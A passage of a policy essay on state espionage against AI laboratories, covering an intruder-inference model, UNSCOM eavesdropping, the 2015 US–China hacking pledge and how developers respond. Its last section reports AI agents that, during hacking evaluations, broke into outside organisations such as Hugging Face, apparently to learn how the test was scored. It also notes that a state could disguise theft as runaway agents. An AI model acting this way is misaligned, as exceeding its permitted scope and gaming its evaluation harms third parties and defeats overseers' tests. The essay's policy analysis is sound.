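States also hack for defence, because a hacking campaign is much easier to stop if the defender has read the attacker's plans. The NSA once broke into the computers that Chinese hackers were working from and learned their past victims, intended targets and tools. Buchanan told Sebenius (2017) that this was great for the Americans, but he wondered what the Chinese would have thought if they had found out.

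Even a defensive intrusion can turn into sabotage. Hackers who wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than a defensive intruder would have had. A spy who reads an AI developer's training logs might also be able to corrupt the training run.

Buchanan expects a government's reaction to depend on how much it trusts the intruding state, how important the network is, and how much it fears hacking in general. All three make the worst interpretation more likely when the states are the United States and China and either thinks the targeted laboratory could decide the balance of power.

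The political scientist Jon Lindsay accepts much of this but doubts that it leads to war. In a review in Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), *Roundtable 10-6*, he observes that states hit by spying or disruptive attacks have done nothing, imposed sanctions, retaliated covertly or otherwise held back. He cites war games in which American officials and officers avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because ordinary weapons seemed more effective. Lindsay also thinks hackers have a reason to restrain themselves, because a failed attempt at sabotage reveals how they got in and makes them lose their access. They may therefore prefer to keep watching.

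The record supports Lindsay so far. But he notes that Buchanan's most dangerous cases involve the most vital systems in the most unstable crises, and a government might see a rival's laboratory as such a system if the laboratory seemed close to superintelligence. Lindsay's point about restraint is also weaker for theft than for sabotage. A saboteur may reveal his presence when the training run fails, whereas a thief who copies the weights leaves everything running and may keep his access.

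### What an intruder's behaviour reveals

A developer might try to infer an intruder's aim from his actions. Suppose half of all intruders are monitors, who only watch, and half are thieves. The developer keeps its model weights in a separate store. Suppose also that 10 per cent of monitors open it, perhaps by mistake, and 80 per cent of thieves do. Out of 200 intruders, 10 monitors and 80 thieves open the store, so an intruder who opens it has about an 11 per cent chance of being a monitor. The other 110 intruders include 90 monitors, so an intruder who leaves the store closed has about an 82 per cent chance of being a monitor.

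Even if the intruder is 82 per cent likely to be a monitor, the developer may want to expel him. Let L be the loss from a theft and M the value of leaving a monitor in place to reassure his government. Expelling him makes sense if 0.18L is greater than 0.82M, or when L is more than about 4.5 times M. The developer would bear most of the loss from a theft, while the whole country would benefit from a calmer rival. A company might therefore expel an intruder whom its government would rather leave alone.

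The result also depends on how common the developer thinks monitors are among intruders. If it thinks only one intruder in ten is a monitor, the chance that an intruder who leaves the store closed is a monitor is 33 per cent instead of 82 per cent.

The inference becomes less reliable once thieves understand it. If developers tolerate intruders who leave the store closed, a thief has good reason to leave it closed too, at least at first. The table is based on the assumptions that monitors still make up half of intruders and that 10 per cent of monitors still open the store.

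| Thieves who open the store | Chance that an intruder who opens it is a monitor | Chance that an intruder who leaves it closed is a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 82% |
| 50% | 17% | 64% |
| 20% | 33% | 53% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, thieves behave exactly like monitors, so the developer learns nothing by watching the store. A thief who wants the weights must eventually open the store, but he can put that off until his last visit. He can also take algorithmic insights from ordinary documents and messages, some of which a monitor would read too.

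Rebecca Slayton, another reviewer in the collection by Nye and colleagues, points out that the longer an intruder stays, the more likely he is to be discovered, and that the target may change its system and lock him out, even by accident. These risks limit how long a thief can imitate a monitor, but they also give him a reason to steal as soon as he gets nervous.

A genuine monitor may also receive new orders. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that his government tells him to steal. If an intruder was 82 per cent likely to be a monitor when the developer found him, he is only 44 per cent likely to still be one a year later (0.82 × 0.95¹²). The developer could therefore judge him correctly at the start and still have its model stolen.

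### What American agencies collected through UN inspectors

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's weapons programmes from 1991 to 1998. American intelligence agencies used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government in at least two ways, and UNSCOM's chairmen apparently knew about only one.

The operation they knew about used commercial scanners to pick up short-range radio messages in which Iraqi security forces gave orders for hiding evidence. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that the United States monitored the coded communications of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces on and off for nearly three years. Those forces also protected Saddam, so the intercepts covered much more than weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Americans gave UNSCOM's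 leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials in Washington blamed Iraq for using the same units to hide evidence and protect Saddam.

Gellman (1999) uncovered the other operation. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 sites, and its inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they had hidden antennas inside to intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The links carried ordinary military communications, which were useful to American war planners but of no interest to UNSCOM. American officials had considered that discovery could discredit arms inspection, but they thought it unlikely and the information worth the risk.

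Gellman relied on anonymous officials and documents describing the operation. Rolf Ekeus, who ran UNSCOM until 1997, found the story hard to believe because Iraqi counterintelligence agents were taking the relay stations apart "all the time". If Gellman's sources were right, the agents apparently did so without finding the antennas. That would be a problem for agreed inspection of AI, whose supporters want the inspected state to dismantle monitoring devices before trusting them. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters. Measuring what a device sends out may therefore be as important as looking inside it.

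The public learned of the first operation in January 1999 and of the antennas that March. A week before the March story, a State Department spokesman had called charges of espionage inside UNSCOM "unfathomable" except as Iraqi propaganda. A laboratory would have little reason to rely on a similar assurance about a device in its data centre.

The revelations came too late to cause the breakdown of the inspections. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, and the inspectors left just before American and British air strikes in December. Iraq had also begun obstructing inspectors long before the eavesdropping of 1996. In June 1991, soldiers fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992, but Iraq had an obvious motive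 for obstruction in 1991 because it still had weapons programmes to hide.

Iraq, however, had accused UNSCOM of spying for years before the newspapers reported it, and its agents listened to inspectors' supposedly secure telephone calls. By early 1998 they had learned that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. As Coe and Vaynman argue, Iraq's later obstruction came from fear for Saddam's safety. Spying probably made that fear worse, but nobody can say whether Iraq would have let the inspectors continue if there had been no spying.

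The reports of January 1999 also said that intelligence from the inspections had helped the United States choose targets for its December strikes. If so, Iraqi officials who feared that monitoring would help an attacker were right.

Exposure made it harder to restart inspections. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, was already facing criticism in the Security Council, and announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. A panel reporting to the Security Council recommended that inspectors' dealings with intelligence agencies be "one-way only", meaning that agencies could supply tips but would receive only what was needed to clarify them. It also recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The draft treaty on superintelligence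 by Scher and colleagues takes the opposite approach, since its international body would pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing.

UNSCOM's successor did not enter Iraq until November 2002. Its chairman, Hans Blix, said in Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* that it had remained independent of intelligence agencies while accepting their help, and that Iraq never refused it access, though it had often refused UNSCOM. This suggests that the one-way rule can work. But by then Iraq also faced the threat of an American invasion, which gave it a strong reason to admit any inspectors.

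### The pledge of 2015

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for their companies' commercial advantage. The pledge covered only hacking for that purpose, so it would not have forbidden a breach the United States had discovered a few months earlier, in which hackers took the records of millions of federal employees. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect in that breach but said that one had to salute the Chinese for the achievement.

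The best public evidence of what happened next comes from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 groups based in China or thought to serve Chinese interests. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, a fall of over 90 per cent. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* lists 13 groups that were still active between late 2015 and the middle of 2016, breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan or attacking targets in countries near China.

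Much of the decline came before the pledge. FireEye dates its start to the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military hackers with commercial espionage. John Carlin, the former Justice Department official who oversaw the case, pointed to it when discussing the decline, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, which may have left military hackers less free to earn money on the side. In the weeks before the summit, American officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions. If the threat of punishment caused most of the decline, the pledge may mainly have recorded a change already under way.

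The fall may also have been smaller than FireEye reported. The Christian Science Monitor quotes a sceptic who thought the sample too small to show a trend. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* suggests that Chinese hackers may have become stealthier or shifted to targets in other countries. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese attacks on Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries almost tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

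Some evidence suggests that the pledge itself mattered. According to Lawfare, attacks on American targets stayed low even in fields that Beijing considered a priority, such as genetic testing. Beijing kept these fields in its five-year plan, which suggests that it had not simply lost interest in foreign technology. But the finding comes from the security industry's data, which would not include attacks that the industry missed.

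FireEye also had trouble interpreting the intrusions that continued. One of its analysts said in Fortune's *China's Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) that hackers still entered networks and packaged up data, which they usually do just before stealing it, but that FireEye had not seen them take it. Fortune also reports that the hackers had installed back doors for later use at two or more American companies, roughly as a patient thief would in the earlier example. A senior American official said at the time that the government was not ready to declare China fully compliant.

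In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the NSA, said that China was well outside the bounds of the 2015 agreement. The next month, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of technology companies for a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general said that their conduct broke the agreement. China denied the accusations. The agreement may have reduced commercial theft for two or three years, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of the prosecutions, the threatened sanctions and Xi's reforms.

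### Whether a line drawn by purpose could hold for AI

The 2015 line was easiest to apply when the target had little to do with security. A state that steals a paint company's recipe can hardly claim to be defending itself. The Christian Science Monitor says the intrusions that continued into 2016 were mainly against semiconductor and chemical companies. The line was harder to apply to some of these, because armies need chips as much as phone makers do.

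AI developers are an even harder case. Suppose Chinese intelligence copies an American model to see whether it exceeds an agreed limit on dangerous skills. The army then uses the copy, and two years later a Chinese company builds a product on it. Only the last step clearly breaks a rule against commercial theft, and it happens in China, where the victim cannot see it. The intelligence service could still truthfully say that it stole the model for security reasons. American agencies could say the same about anything they took from a Chinese developer, since their government has told them to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects that affect national security.

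According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, Soviet officials held during the Cold War that satellites could lawfully photograph the ground to check compliance with a treaty but not to gather military intelligence. Nobody could separate the two purposes in practice, but this caused little trouble because both superpowers wanted the photographs and the only sure way to stop a satellite was to attack it.

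The two governments had more difficulty with telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends back during a test flight. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, each could encrypt these signals unless doing so impeded verification. The treaty limited how heavy a load a missile could carry, but the signals that showed this also helped in estimating the missile's accuracy, which was not limited. The Soviet Union had begun encrypting telemetry in the 1970s, after learning from its own spies how much the Americans could intercept. It continued to do so after the treaty, and in 1984 Ronald Reagan accused it of violating the understanding on encryption.

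Training logs are more like missile telemetry than missile silos, since they contain both evidence and secrets, and a developer can easily hide them. If governments allowed spying only for verification, each would probably accuse the other of going too far, and both would have a defensible reason to hide more.

Governments could instead base a rule on what a spy takes, for example by forbidding the copying of weights for any reason. A developer that found signs of a 2-terabyte transfer would not have to guess the spy's purpose. Like the 2015 pledge, such a rule could forbid one kind of spying without formally permitting the rest. But it would not protect ideas that a spy can remember. To prove a breach, a developer might have to reveal how its defences worked, and it would also have to show which country was responsible.

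### How developers and governments respond now

Developers have mostly responded to the threat of espionage by restricting access to their work. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had started checking fingerprints at some doors, kept some technology on offline computers, and blocked unapproved outgoing connections. It had also restricted discussion of sensitive projects. For example, staff developing one of its reasoning models had to check that colleagues were on the project before discussing it in shared offices.

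Chinese authorities have concentrated more on people. They have reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, and *The Information* reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Travel limits make it harder for American intelligence to recruit Chinese researchers, but they also prevent ordinary meetings where researchers from the two countries might learn what the other side is working on. A foreign analyst cannot tell whether a laboratory keeps its staff at home to protect legitimate research or to hide a violation.

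Governments have answered known or suspected theft with prosecutions, sanctions and public accusations. The dispute over distillation and the case of Linwei Ding have followed this pattern, and Beijing has threatened unspecified countermeasures over the sanctions on Ding's company. These responses are closer to the restraint Lindsay describes than to the spiral Buchanan fears. No government has publicly admitted to the kind of sabotage MAIM relies on.

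None of these responses is milder for a spy who monitors than for one who steals. Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly gave each other's spies some leeway during the Cold War, but he thinks it is an open question whether the United States and China would do the same over AI. For now, a Chinese spy who read only training logs could expect much the same treatment from the FBI as one who copied the model, and China would probably treat an American caught in one of its laboratories no better.

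### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026, targets had to start considering that an intruder might not be working for anyone. Attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that a swarm of its AI agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

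If the July attack had hit a Chinese laboratory, its staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders and might well have traced them to an American company. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI had not identified its own agents as the likely attackers, so neither it nor the American government could have offered an honest explanation.

The possibility of accidental intrusion weakens the earlier inference that an intruder who opens the store of weights is a thief. Suppose that 40 per cent of intruders are monitors, 40 per cent are thieves and 20 per cent are stray AI agents, and that half of the stray agents open the store. An intruder who opens it then has a 70 per cent chance of being a thief, down from 89 per cent, which gives the target a reason to retaliate more slowly. Nina Kollars makes a similar argument about human hackers in the collection by Nye and colleagues. Some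 hackers work for a state, some for themselves and some for both, and a government that cannot tell which kind it has caught may decide not to escalate.

Because of the same uncertainty, a government caught stealing weights could blame a company's runaway agents, and after the incidents of 2026 the story would be believable. The government could run its operation through agents on a company's servers to make the story more convincing.

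Either government could use the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September to warn the other as soon as it learned that an agent had escaped. A warning that arrived before the victim noticed anything would be fairly convincing. After an accusation, the government would need better evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a record of what it did, which the developer might not want to reveal. If the agent had copied any weights, its owner could promise to delete them, but the victim could not check that no copy remained.
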